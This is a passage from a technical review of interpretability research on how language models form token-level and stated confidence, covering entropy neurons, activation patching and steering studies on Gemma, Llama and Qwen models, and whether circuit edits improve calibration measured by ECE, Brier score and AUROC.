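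ECE alone could mislead, however, because anything that makes an overconfident model less confident lowers its ECE. Even an irrelevant set of neurons might therefore appear to help. One control would be to swap random sets of neurons from the same layer. Another would be to set each entropy neuron to its average SFT activation instead of its SFT activation on the particular question. If the averages worked just as well, post-training would have lowered the neurons' general level of activity, which a single temperature could also correct. If the question-specific activations gave a better Brier score, the neurons would be carrying information about which answers are likely to be wrong. The reverse swap would be a further test, since putting the DPO version's activations into the SFT version should make it overconfident.

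The swap would miss the case in the third row of the table, where the neuron's activation is 9 in both models and its effect shrinks because the readable part has grown. To test for this, researchers could shorten the readable part of the overconfident model's residual stream to its length in the other model, without changing the null space, and measure the ECE again. They could also repeat the original swap with the normalization's divisor frozen. Any remaining improvement would come from the neurons' direct effect on individual logits.

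Existing evidence suggests that these neurons explain only a small share of the calibration gap. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed its entropy by only about 3%, while DPO raised the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B by 10 percentage points. But the ablation preserved each neuron's average activation, which post-training might lower, so the neurons could matter more than the ablation suggests.

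## Is stated confidence computed separately from token probabilities?

Confidence-regulating neurons change token probabilities, but most users see only the confidence that the model states in words or numbers. These words or numbers are also tokens, which the model usually generates after the answer. Whether entropy neurons could change them depends on how the model computes its stated confidence.

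There are two main accounts of stated confidence. On the readout account, it reflects the same signal that produced the answer, so a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 95% will write a number near 95. On the evaluation account, the model does further computation on the question and the finished answer to assess how well they fit together.

Both accounts predict that stated confidence and token probability will often rise and fall together, since easy questions tend to raise both. Their predictions differ most when the model is wrong. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, with a probability of 80%. A pure readout of that probability would give a stated confidence of about 80%. A separate evaluation could use information that played no part in choosing the answer, such as a link between Canberra and the Australian parliament, and arrive at 30%. The evaluation could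 also be biased towards the chosen answer, just as people tend to become more confident in an option once they have chosen it.

### Where in the text the confidence first appears

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained open model from Google, where they are employed. The model answered trivia questions and got 77% right. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt, which ended by asking for one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), with no reasoning first. Gemma's labels were reasonably informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

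Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. The request for a rating comes after the answer. If the newline right after the answer already contains information that controls the rating, the model must have computed that information before it processed the request. Kumaran and colleagues call this cached retrieval. The alternative is just-in-time computation, in which the model computes its confidence at the final colon, immediately before writing the label.

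They began with steering. For each position, the steering vector was the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 questions it had rated "Almost certain" and on 25 it had rated "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector shouldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled it to 6% or 15% of the residual stream's typical length and added or subtracted it at one position and one layer at a time.

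| Position | Role | Did steering change the rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | Produces the first answer token | No |
| First answer token | Part of the answer | No |
| Last answer token | Part of the answer | Yes |
| Newline after the answer | First position after the complete answer | Yes, most at layers 21–25 |
| Token after that newline | Control | No |
| Earlier colon in the instructions | Control | No |
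| Final colon | Produces the confidence label | Yes, most at layers 30–35 |

The effect at the newline peaks a little over a third of the way through Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers, and the effect at the final colon peaks about halfway through. This order fits cached retrieval, because information has to exist at the newline before attention can carry it to the final colon.

The colon before the answer provides the most direct test of the readout account, because its activations turn into the logits for the first answer token. If stated confidence depended on those logits, changing the activations should change it, but steering, patching and ablation there had no effect. A linear probe at the colon explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the newline. Steering is the weakest of these tests, because the vector points from low to high stated confidence,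 which may not be the direction that raises the answer's probability. Ablation is stronger because it removes the activation's information about the particular question, at least from that layer onwards.

Gemma's prompt began by introducing a question and an answer the model had given before. That opening may be a cue that an evaluation is coming, so the experiment doesn't establish that Gemma computes its confidence in every answer it gives in an ordinary conversation.

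### Patching, ablation and swaps

Steering shows that an added vector can change the rating, but not that the model normally uses what is stored at the newline. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the embeddings of all the answer tokens with averages from 100 other trials, which hid the answer from the model. They did this for 200 questions on which Gemma had been confident, and its ratings collapsed to the lowest label. They then restored the original activation at a single position and layer. With $M$ for the rating, the recovery is

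$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none (−1.4%). If a rating had dropped from 0.85 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered almost all of the lost confidence, as expected, because the model produces the label directly from those activations.

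Kumaran and colleagues also ran the converse test, which they call noising. They left the answer intact and replaced the newline's activation with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This changed some ratings, and the effect was again largest at layer 25. Ablating the final colon had an effect only after layer 30, and ablating the token after the newline had none. The disruption was partial, so Gemma doesn't depend entirely on the newline at any one layer.

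The swap experiment suggests that the newline stores information about confidence, rather than only an answer that the model evaluates later. The researchers took the newline's activation from one question and inserted it into another, matching the two for question and answer length. If the newline stored only the answer's content, the model's confidence about the donor question shouldn't affect the new rating. But activations from low-confidence questions lowered high ratings, and activations from high-confidence questions raised low ones, well beyond the disturbance from swapping between two questions with similar ratings. The effect peaked at layer 26.

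The swaps show that the newline holds general information about confidence, but not where that information came from. A summary of the answer's token probabilities, stored at the newline, would transfer between questions in the same way.

These interventions were mild, with the altered activations keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, although the stronger steering vectors pushed them slightly outside the natural range of variation between questions. The same shifts at the control token had no effect, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results.

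### The route from the answer to the rating

To trace how the information travels, Kumaran and colleagues set chosen attention weights to zero, which blocked attention from one position to another. When they blocked attention from the final colon to the question or the answer, about 10% of the labels changed, no more than when they blocked attention to the control token. Gemma therefore doesn't evaluate the answer from scratch at the final colon.

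Blocking the link between the final colon and the newline also made no difference with the original prompt, probably because the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between them can pass the information along. So the researchers wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the link then changed about 21% of the ratings, with the effect peaking at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the link from the answer to the newline changed about 20%, peaking earlier, at layers 22 to 28. So the information seems to move from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon.

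This route explains only part of the effect. In the longer prompt, 70% of the labels changed when no later token could read the answer. Letting only the newline read it reduced that to 40%. The remaining changes presumably occurred because instruction tokens that normally read the answer directly were blocked from doing so. Many of those tokens come after the request for a rating has begun, so some of Gemma's evaluation may happen on request, though not at the final colon. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant route in the settings they studied, but allow for others.

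The main pattern held when Gemma gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and on math problems and MMLU. On MMLU the swaps worked mainly in one direction, raising low ratings, perhaps because nearly all of Gemma's ratings there were high. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model with 28 layers, gave similar results, although steering had weaker effects.

They also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral AI, which rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". Patching and swapping at the newline worked as before, but ablating the newline had no effect. Probes found information about the coming rating throughout the reasoning text, increasing towards the end, so this information could probably reach the final colon without passing through the newline.

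### How much the token probabilities explain

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored confidence signal is just a summary of token probabilities. They tried to predict the model's stated confidence from six measures of the answer's token log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, first value and last value. Individually, the measures explained between 2.5% and 10.1% of the variance in stated confidence, and all six together explained 10.0%. The combined figure can be lower than the best single one because the figures come from held-out data.

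Adding the newline's activations to the regression raised the explained variance by 38 percentage points at the best layer:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{base}} = 0.48 - 0.10 = 0.38$$

This is strong evidence that Gemma's ratings aren't simply a linear function of its answer tokens' probabilities. It is weaker evidence for a separate evaluation, because the six measures omit much of the information in the token probabilities. For example, they omit the probability of the second-best answer. They also don't add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, so a model that splits its probability between "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" appears less confident than it is. The newline's activations could contain some of this information and still derive from the process that produced the answer.

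Another possible weakness is that the log-probabilities and the ratings came from different runs. In the run that produced the answers, Gemma also rated its confidence, and those ratings explained only 40% of the variance in the later ones, so the ratings are unstable. But this instability isn't hiding a strong link to token probability, because within a single run the mean log-probability explained even less of the variance in the ratings, 4.9% compared with 8.4% across runs.

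If Gemma does evaluate its answers separately, the evaluation isn't especially good. The mean log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for stated confidence. (The studies cited in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* disagree about which signal is generally better.)

### Evidence that uncertainty and recall share components

A study from the year before seems to suggest the opposite. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a model's uncertainty comes largely from the same parts of the network as its answers. They tested eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, both base and post-trained, mostly on questions that depend on recalling facts.

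For each question, the researchers sampled 32 answers and counted how many were right. They then trained a probe to predict that proportion from the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. They didn't ask the models to state their confidence. The probe's prediction is called P(IK), for "probability that I know".

In one experiment, they erased the subject of a question, such as "Prince Edward Island" in a question about its official language, and then restored the original activations at one location at a time. If the same components support the answer and the uncertainty, each restoration should bring back both to the same degree. With $m$ for the probability of the right first token and $p$ for the probe's output, the prediction is

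$$\frac{\hat m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A restoration that brings the probe's output halfway back should also bring the right token's probability halfway back. This rule explained more than 60% of the variance in most cases. In 403 of 414 tests on single questions, it did better than it would with randomly shuffled locations, at the 5% significance level.

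Teplica and colleagues also switched off whole attention layers and MLPs, one at a time. Layers that mattered for accuracy tended to matter for the probe too. This relationship was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but it explained a median of only 33% of the variance. Switching off random sets of layers together gave similar results.

Some of the overlap is built into the design, because the probe reads the same activations that the model turns into its first answer token. Damage to those activations will often affect both the probe and the answer. The interventions are also coarse, since one MLP layer contains thousands of neurons and two separate mechanisms in the same layer would look shared. The experiments still found some differences. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" made the right answer less likely but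 the probe more confident. The attention heads that carried the answer to the end of the prompt were also often in different layers from those that carried the uncertainty.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Kumaran and colleagues compared positions in the text, while Teplica and colleagues compared parts of the network. The same MLP runs at every position, so a model could use the same layers to recall "Canberra" as its answer and again at the newline to check that answer. The studies also measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's own rating after it had answered, while Teplica and colleagues measured a trained classifier's prediction beforehand. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a study of when models decline to answer, reports that activations just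 before the answer predict both stated and token-level confidence, which suggests that the two partly share a source.

Even if stated confidence and token probabilities come from the same internal signal, stated confidence may not reflect that signal accurately. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) proposes that a small set of model components produces high stated confidence whether or not the answer is right.

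### The gap between stated confidence and accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that a model's stated confidence may be poor because the model doesn't use the information it has about its own accuracy when it writes the rating. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, mostly as base models, and asked for confidence before the answer, whereas Kumaran and colleagues asked for it afterwards. They used one prompt to ask the model to solve a problem and another to ask how confident it was that it could solve the problem, with an instruction not to try.

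In Qwen2.5-7B, one linear probe explained 55% of the variance in how often the model solved a problem, and another explained 85% of the variance in its stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of success and its stated confidence separately.

The cosine alone is weak evidence of separation, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and different sets of probe weights can make similar predictions. So Miao and Ungar looked for up to ten directions that predicted each quantity and removed one set at a time. The confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its explained variance without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96% without the confidence directions. Each probe failed completely when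 they removed its own quantity's directions. This is much better evidence, although the 72% suggests some overlap in at least one layer.

Miao and Ungar's results are less clear-cut. They compared the average difference between high- and low-confidence activations with the average difference between high- and low-accuracy activations, without training probes. These two directions had a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When the model was told to give both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the directions partly opposed each other. Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning that interferes with the confidence signal. But in their combined prompt the rating comes before the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may be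 enough to cause the change.

Steering with the confidence direction tests whether it affects what the model writes. The steering vector came from prompts that told the model how cautious to be, for example to keep its confidence below 20 on most problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest settings lowered average stated confidence on trivia questions from 48% to 18% or raised it to 88%. A vector from math problems also worked on trivia, and vectors from base models worked in their post-trained versions. These vectors were up to 75% as long as a typical activation, compared with at most 15% in the main Gemma experiments. They clearly control the number the model writes, but they may do so by having the same effect as an instruction to write a high or low number.

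Miao and Ungar then combined the two directions. For each math problem, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the chance of success and chose a steering strength that would, on average, make the stated confidence match that estimate.

| Base model | ECE, token-level | ECE, stated | ECE, stated after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
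| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement is large, but the accuracy information comes from the external probe. Reading the probe's estimate directly would give a calibrated number without steering the model. The result therefore supports only the claim that the activations contain information about likely success that the models' own ratings reflect poorly. That information may partly reflect how hard the problem looks. Miao and Ungar don't compare their probe with a classifier that sees only the words of the question, as Ghosh and colleagues did with theirs.

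The token-level ECEs in the table are also much worse than those for stated confidence, though both signals were badly calibrated on these problems. This might be because a model that has just written out a solution is almost certain to repeat its result as the final answer, whether or not the solution is right.

### What entropy neurons can do at the confidence word

None of these experiments isolates entropy neurons. Kumaran and colleagues replaced or shifted the whole residual stream at a given position and layer, and never ablated single neurons in the last layer. They suggest that their work describes the computation upstream of entropy neurons, but they didn't test whether the signal at the newline affects those neurons. The architecture does limit what entropy neurons can do.

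While the model is writing its answer, entropy neurons in the last MLP can barely influence the confidence it states later. Attention in each layer reads the activations that enter that layer. The last MLP writes its output after the last attention step, so no later position can read that output, and it affects only the probabilities of the next token. These neurons can therefore change the stated confidence only by changing which answer token the model samples.

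Suppose researchers ablated the entropy neurons at the answer positions only, and this raised the answer's probability from 70% to 90% without changing the text. The model's stated confidence would stay exactly the same, because later positions in a standard transformer don't have access to the final probabilities at earlier positions. Stated confidence therefore can't be a literal readout of those probabilities. At most, it could be an estimate based on earlier layers, before the entropy neurons adjust the probabilities.

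Entropy neurons also act at the final colon, where the model chooses a confidence label, and can change how evenly probability is spread across the labels. Suppose the only labels are "Almost certain", "Better than even" and "No chance", with values of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.05. In the table, their logits are 4, 2 and 0 for one answer and 0, 2 and 4 for another. An entropy neuron then halves all the logits.

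| | Top label | Its probability | Average over the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer, before | Almost certain | 87% | 0.89 |
| Confident answer, after | Almost certain | 67% | 0.77 |
| Doubtful answer, before | No chance | 87% | 0.12 |
| Doubtful answer, after | No chance | 67% | 0.25 |

If the model always writes the most likely label, as in the Gemma experiments, the user sees no difference. If it samples, the user sees "Almost certain" less often. Methods that average the possible ratings, weighted by probability, would also detect the change. But flattening the label probabilities doesn't always express more doubt about the answer. The neuron pulls the averages for both the confident and the doubtful answer towards the middle, which makes the doubtful one look more trustworthy.

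Entropy neurons could also change which of two nearly tied labels the model picks, and token frequency neurons could have a larger effect. "No" is a much more common word than "Almost", so a push towards common tokens could favor "No chance" regardless of the answer. No study here tests either possibility.

Kumaran and colleagues recorded the value of the chosen label, how often its first token changed, and the gap between its logit and the average logit of the other labels. Rescaling the logits alone at the final colon would affect only the gap. The steering and swap experiments changed the labels, so their effect can't have come from entropy neurons rescaling the logits at the confidence word.

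## Do edits to the stated-confidence circuit produce better calibration?

The experiments on Gemma 3 27B showed where in the text stated confidence forms, but not which model components produce it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues searched for these components in two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Editing the components while the models ran sharply reduced the ECE of stated confidence, in one case to 0.018. There is much less evidence that the edits made stated confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

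### How the researchers found the circuit

The models answered three sets of questions: PopQA (14,267 short factual questions on subjects from famous to obscure), NQOpen (3,610 questions from Google searches) and MMLU. In a second step, they stated their confidence in each answer as a number from 0 to 99.

To find the source of overconfidence, the researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, and asked the model for its confidence again. For example, the model answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the researchers changed this to "politician". They searched using only the questions where this swap lowered the confidence, meaning that the model had stated higher confidence in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

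A written number doesn't change smoothly with the activations, so the researchers based the search on the "target-set logit difference". This measure compares the logits of high numbers (70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99) with those of low numbers (0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30). The larger the difference, the more the model leans towards stating high confidence.

They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to this difference. Patching the connections one at a time would be slow, so they used gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each activation. A single gradient can mislead, because a component that already has its full effect may have a gradient near zero. The method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, therefore averages the gradient over a path between the two runs. If $x_e$ is the activation on connection $e$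 and $\mathcal{L}$ is the logit difference, the score is

$$\phi(e) = \bigl(x_e^{\text{own}} - x_e^{\text{true}}\bigr)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_e(\gamma)}\,d\gamma$$

where γ moves the activation from its value with the true answer (0) to its value with the model's own answer (1). If a single activation were 3 with the model's own answer and 1 with the true one, and the average gradient were 0.5, the connection would get a score of 1. It would account for about one unit of the logit difference.

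MLP layers and attention heads in the middle and late layers scored highest, acting at the final position, where the model writes the number. Removing the components that Zhao and colleagues found eliminated 74 to 79% of the signal. When they repeated the search in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top ten components on NQOpen were the MLPs of the last ten layers. Each of these MLPs contains thousands of neurons, so the circuit's parts are large, although Zhao and colleagues call the circuit compact.

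### What the circuit responds to

Replacing the model's answer with the true one changes the answer's wording and length as well as its truth. To find out which of these changes mattered, the researchers tried other substitutes in Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA. The table gives averages over many questions, with the Feilden question as an example.

| Substitute for the model's wrong answer | Change in logit difference | Top ten components in common with the main search |
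|---|---|---|
| True answer ("politician") | −8.50 | 10 |
| True answer in other words ("political leader") | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer ("priest") | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length ("board game") | −8.68 | 7 |

A false answer lowered the measure almost as much as the correct answer did. The circuit therefore seems to respond to whether the model gave the answer, largely regardless of whether the answer is correct.

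This conclusion is limited because the original search covered only questions where the truth lowered confidence. Repeating it on questions where the truth raised confidence turned up mostly attention heads, and the two searches had none of their top ten components in common. So Qwen2.5-3B apparently has some components that favor the truth on certain questions and are separate from the overconfidence circuit.

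The researchers also used the same questions to search for the components that produce the answer itself. Three of the top ten matched those of the confidence circuit. The researchers take this as evidence that stated confidence is poorly connected to the model's factual recall, which Teplica and colleagues had found to share components with its uncertainty. But the comparison used only questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered wrongly, and recall may work differently when the model answers correctly.

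Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) had already made a stronger claim in *ADVICE*, that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer. For each question, they gave Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B different answers and compared the probabilities that each model then assigned to the confidence labels. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for those with no overlap. For most pairs of answers, the divergence was close to 0.

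However, the divergence can be low even when a model's stated confidence depends on its answer. Suppose a model gives its top confidence label a probability of 97% after one answer and 85% after another. The divergence is only 0.02, although the other labels together have become five times as likely. The stated confidence of a model that nearly always picks the top label will therefore seem unaffected by its answers, even when they have some effect.

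A second test avoids this problem. Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, and both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still stated high confidence. This conflicts with Kumaran and colleagues' results on Gemma 3 27B, where hiding the answer made confidence fall to the lowest label. Kumaran and colleagues used a larger model and hid the answer differently, and either difference could explain the conflict.

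Further evidence suggests that stated confidence depends on the answer but hardly on whether it is correct. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang gave five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answers to questions and asked only for the probability that each answer was right. The models gave the correct answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. On questions they had got wrong, they gave their own wrong answers about as much confidence as the correct ones. But average confidence fell to 18% when the supplied answer came from an unrelated question, so stated confidence did depend on whether the answer was the right kind.

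In one comparison, wording had a larger effect than truth. Two correct names for the same thing differed by 11 points on average, with the more familiar name scoring higher.

Models also assign higher confidence to answers presented as their own, by up to 26% across the six open models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Overconfidence fell when the answer was presented as the user's. This change requires no access to the model's internals, so it is a useful baseline for more complicated edits.

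### What the edits did to ECE

Zhao and colleagues edited the top-ranked components by mean ablation and by steering, always at the final position. The steering vector was the average difference between a component's output after the model's own wrong answers and its output after the true ones, and the researchers subtracted a fraction α of it:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[h_i^{\text{own}} - h_i^{\text{true}}\bigr], \qquad \hat h = h - \alpha\, v$$

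On the questions used to build the vector, an α of 1 would move the average output from its value for the model's own answers to its value for the true answers. The best results usually came with α between 0.5 and 0.6, and stronger steering made calibration worse again.

The models' stated confidence needed a large correction. On PopQA, Qwen2.5-3B stated an average confidence of 66% but, judging by its ECE, was right about 17% of the time. The table shows the ECE before and after the best edit.

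| Model | PopQA | NQOpen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.281 → 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570 → 0.018 | 0.507 → 0.088 | 0.171 → 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.647 → 0.068 | 0.626 → 0.109 | not reported |

Steering gave the lowest ECE in every case except Llama on PopQA, where mean ablation reached 0.018 and steering 0.020. Mean ablation was unreliable elsewhere. It barely changed ECE for Llama on MMLU (0.171 to 0.166) or for Qwen2.5-7B on NQOpen (0.626 to 0.615).

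These results are good evidence that the components influence the number a model states, but the edits are less impressive as a calibration method. The researchers compared them on four of the model–dataset pairs with ordinary recalibration, which leaves the model unchanged and remaps its stated numbers using questions with known answers. At least one ordinary method beat the best edit every time. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to the chance of being right, brought Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on NQOpen to 0.016, compared with 0.103 for steering. On MMLU, temperature scaling brought Llama's ECE to 0.021, compared with 0.074.

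The comparison probably favored the edits, because the researchers picked the best steering strength from results on the full set of questions, but fitted the ordinary methods on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. They don't claim that the edits outperform recalibration, and present them mainly as a test of the circuit. A strength of 0.6 worked fairly well on all the sets, so a user might not need to tune it each time.

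### Is the edited confidence better than a constant?

An edit can lower ECE just by lowering every stated confidence, so the edited models should at least achieve a Brier score below $a(1-a)$, the score of a model that always states its overall accuracy $a$.

After mean ablation, Llama-3.2-3B's Brier score on PopQA was 0.161, which is what a constant would score at an accuracy of about 20%. The recalibration results suggest that its accuracy was close to that. Temperature scaling can only pull a stated confidence towards 50%, so when a model is usually wrong but states high numbers, the best temperature puts nearly every answer at about 50%. The ECE is then roughly 0.50 minus the accuracy. Llama's ECE after temperature scaling was 0.302, which implies an accuracy of 20%. (The same method gives 20% for Qwen2.5-3B on NQOpen, where its average stated confidence and its ECE imply 21%.)

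The table extends the check to other datasets. Qwen's accuracy figures follow from its average stated confidence and its ECE. Llama's accuracy figure for NQOpen comes from temperature scaling, and its figure for MMLU comes from *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same model with different prompts.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Brier score after the best edit | Brier score of a constant |
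|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | about 20% | 0.161 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | about 26% | 0.199 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | about 61% | 0.242 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 21% | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 62% | 0.263 | 0.234 |

Steering cut Qwen's Brier score on NQOpen from 0.485 to 0.159, but stating the same confidence for every answer would have achieved nearly all of that improvement. This is the only case where steering clearly beats a constant, and the margin is just 0.006. On MMLU, Qwen would have scored better by stating 62% every time.

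This doesn't prove that the edited scores contain no information. The Brier score responds only weakly to a modest ability to rank answers. At 20% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.6 would improve a perfectly calibrated model's score by only about 0.003 (assuming bell-shaped scores for right and wrong answers). For Qwen on NQOpen, the published figures do show some discrimination. The calibration part of the Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the ECE, so

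$$\text{resolution} \;\ge\; a(1-a) + \mathrm{ECE}^2 - \text{Brier} = 0.165 + 0.011 - 0.159 \approx 0.016$$

That is about a tenth of what perfect discrimination would give. The same formula gives a negative bound for the unedited model, which is uninformative, so the edit may have preserved discrimination the model already had.

Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would directly measure how well the model's stated confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Hager and colleagues measured it for unedited Llama-3.2-3B and found 0.548 on MMLU and 0.545 on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. Both scores are only slightly better than chance, which is 0.5.

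There is also reason to expect little improvement, because steering subtracts the same vectors whether the answer is right or wrong and so adds no information about which answers are right. It could still raise the AUROC somewhat by separating answers that had all received the same high number. For example, if a model states 90 for every answer but leans towards 80 on the doubtful ones, a uniform push downwards could make its stated numbers reflect that difference. Miao and Ungar's steering did add information about which answers are right, because a probe set its strength for each question.

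### Training a model to take account of its answer

Fine-tuning has clearer effects on discrimination. Seo and colleagues took TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They then trained the model on an objective with four parts, which push apart the distributions over confidence labels for the two answers, make average confidence higher for the correct answer, push the two averages to sum to 100%, and preserve the model's ability to answer. One to two thousand training examples per model were enough.

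In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.770 on TriviaQA and from 0.508 to 0.692 on MMLU, which the training had not included. ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.104 on TriviaQA and from 0.269 to 0.086 on MMLU. The model's accuracy hardly changed. AUROC rose less on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, from 0.505 to 0.579.

Comparing the trained model with a constant confidence level leads to the same conclusion. On TriviaQA, where the model was about 78% accurate, always stating that accuracy as its confidence would give a Brier score of 0.173, and the model scored 0.148 (lower is better). On MMLU, the constant would score 0.220 and the model scored 0.207. On LogiQA, however, the constant would score 0.243 and the model scored 0.301, so the training did not generalize well to logic problems.

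After training, the models also attended more to the answer, and their confidence dropped when padding replaced it. Seo and colleagues conclude that ignoring the answer is a primary cause of overconfidence. The training doesn't isolate that cause, because it also provides information about which answers were right. A model can't learn to rate right answers above wrong ones without using the answers, so its confidence would come to depend more on them whatever had caused the overconfidence.

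Hager and colleagues got a similar improvement from a different kind of training. They sampled 100 answers to each question, grouped matching answers, and used questions with known answers to convert each answer's frequency into a probability of being right. They then trained the model to attach one of five labels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". On MMLU, the AUROC of Llama-3.2-3B, the smaller of the models they tested there, rose from 0.548 to 0.743. On SocialIQA, it rose from 0.545 to 0.784. But accuracy fell from 61% to 53% on MMLU and from 69% to 65% on SocialIQA.

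### Could entropy neurons be part of the circuit?

The top components in both 3-billion-parameter models include the last MLP layer (layer 35 in Qwen2.5-3B and layer 27 in Llama-3.2-3B). In Qwen2.5-7B, the last MLP layer ranks first on both PopQA and NQOpen. If these models have entropy neurons, they are in that layer, so they could account for some of the circuit's effect. Zhao and colleagues don't propose this; it is an inference from the architecture. The layer could also rank high because thousands of its other neurons write directly to the logits.

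The logit difference can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the number 90 has a logit of 20 and the number 20 has a logit of 12, a difference of 8. A neuron that directly lowers the logit of 90 by 4 reduces the difference to 4. An entropy neuron that doubles the normalization's divisor turns the logits into 10 and 6, which also reduces the difference to 4. The gradients in the attribution method pass through the normalization, so the scores combine the two effects, as does the 74 to 79% loss of signal in the removal tests.

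The change in ECE is more informative. If a model writes its most likely number, rescaling can't change what it writes. To make it write 20 instead of 90, an edit must lower the logit of 90 relative to that of 20 by more than 8, which only a direct push can do. Llama's ECE on PopQA could not have fallen from 0.570 to 0.018 without large changes in the stated numbers, so direct pushes probably caused most of the drop. If the model sampled its numbers instead, rescaling could have contributed more.

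Entropy neurons may even have reduced the effect of the edits. Most of those studied make the output less certain, which shrinks the difference between high and low numbers. Removing their contribution would widen that difference, whereas the removal tests narrowed it. If entropy neurons did offset some of the narrowing, the direct pushes are stronger than the combined figure suggests. But mean ablation sets a neuron to its average activation, so whether it widens or narrows the difference depends on whether the neuron was more or less active than usual when the model wrote its confidence.

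Researchers could separate the two routes by splitting the last MLP layer's output $m$ at the final position into the part in the effective null space and the rest:

$$m = V_0V_0^{\top}m + \bigl(I - V_0V_0^{\top}\bigr)m$$

As before, the columns of $V_0$ span the effective null space, here calculated after multiplying the normalization's learned scale into the unembedding matrix. The first step would be to check whether Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B have such directions and neurons that write to them, since the entropy neuron studies in the earlier sections didn't include either model.

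The researchers would then run the model with its own wrong answer and replace only the null-space part with its value from the run with the true answer. Almost all of any change in the logit difference would come from the divisor. Next they would replace only the other part and freeze the divisor at its original value, so any change would come from that part's direct effect on the logits. The two effects need not add up to the total, because changing the divisor also rescales the direct effect.

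Recording the stated number in each run would show which route affects the confidence the user sees. Repeating both replacements on questions the model answered correctly, and calculating AUROC as well as ECE, would show whether either route helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

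## Could steering entropy neurons reduce confident hallucinations?

No published experiment appears to have steered entropy neurons and then counted a model's false answers. In the closest work, Kuleshova and colleagues ablated these neurons during question answering and measured the entropy, but their method for detecting hallucinations adjusts a score without changing the model's text. Tighidet and colleagues examined the text, but they recorded whether each answer came from the prompt or from training, not whether it was true. Still, the mechanism is understood well enough to infer much of what steering could do.

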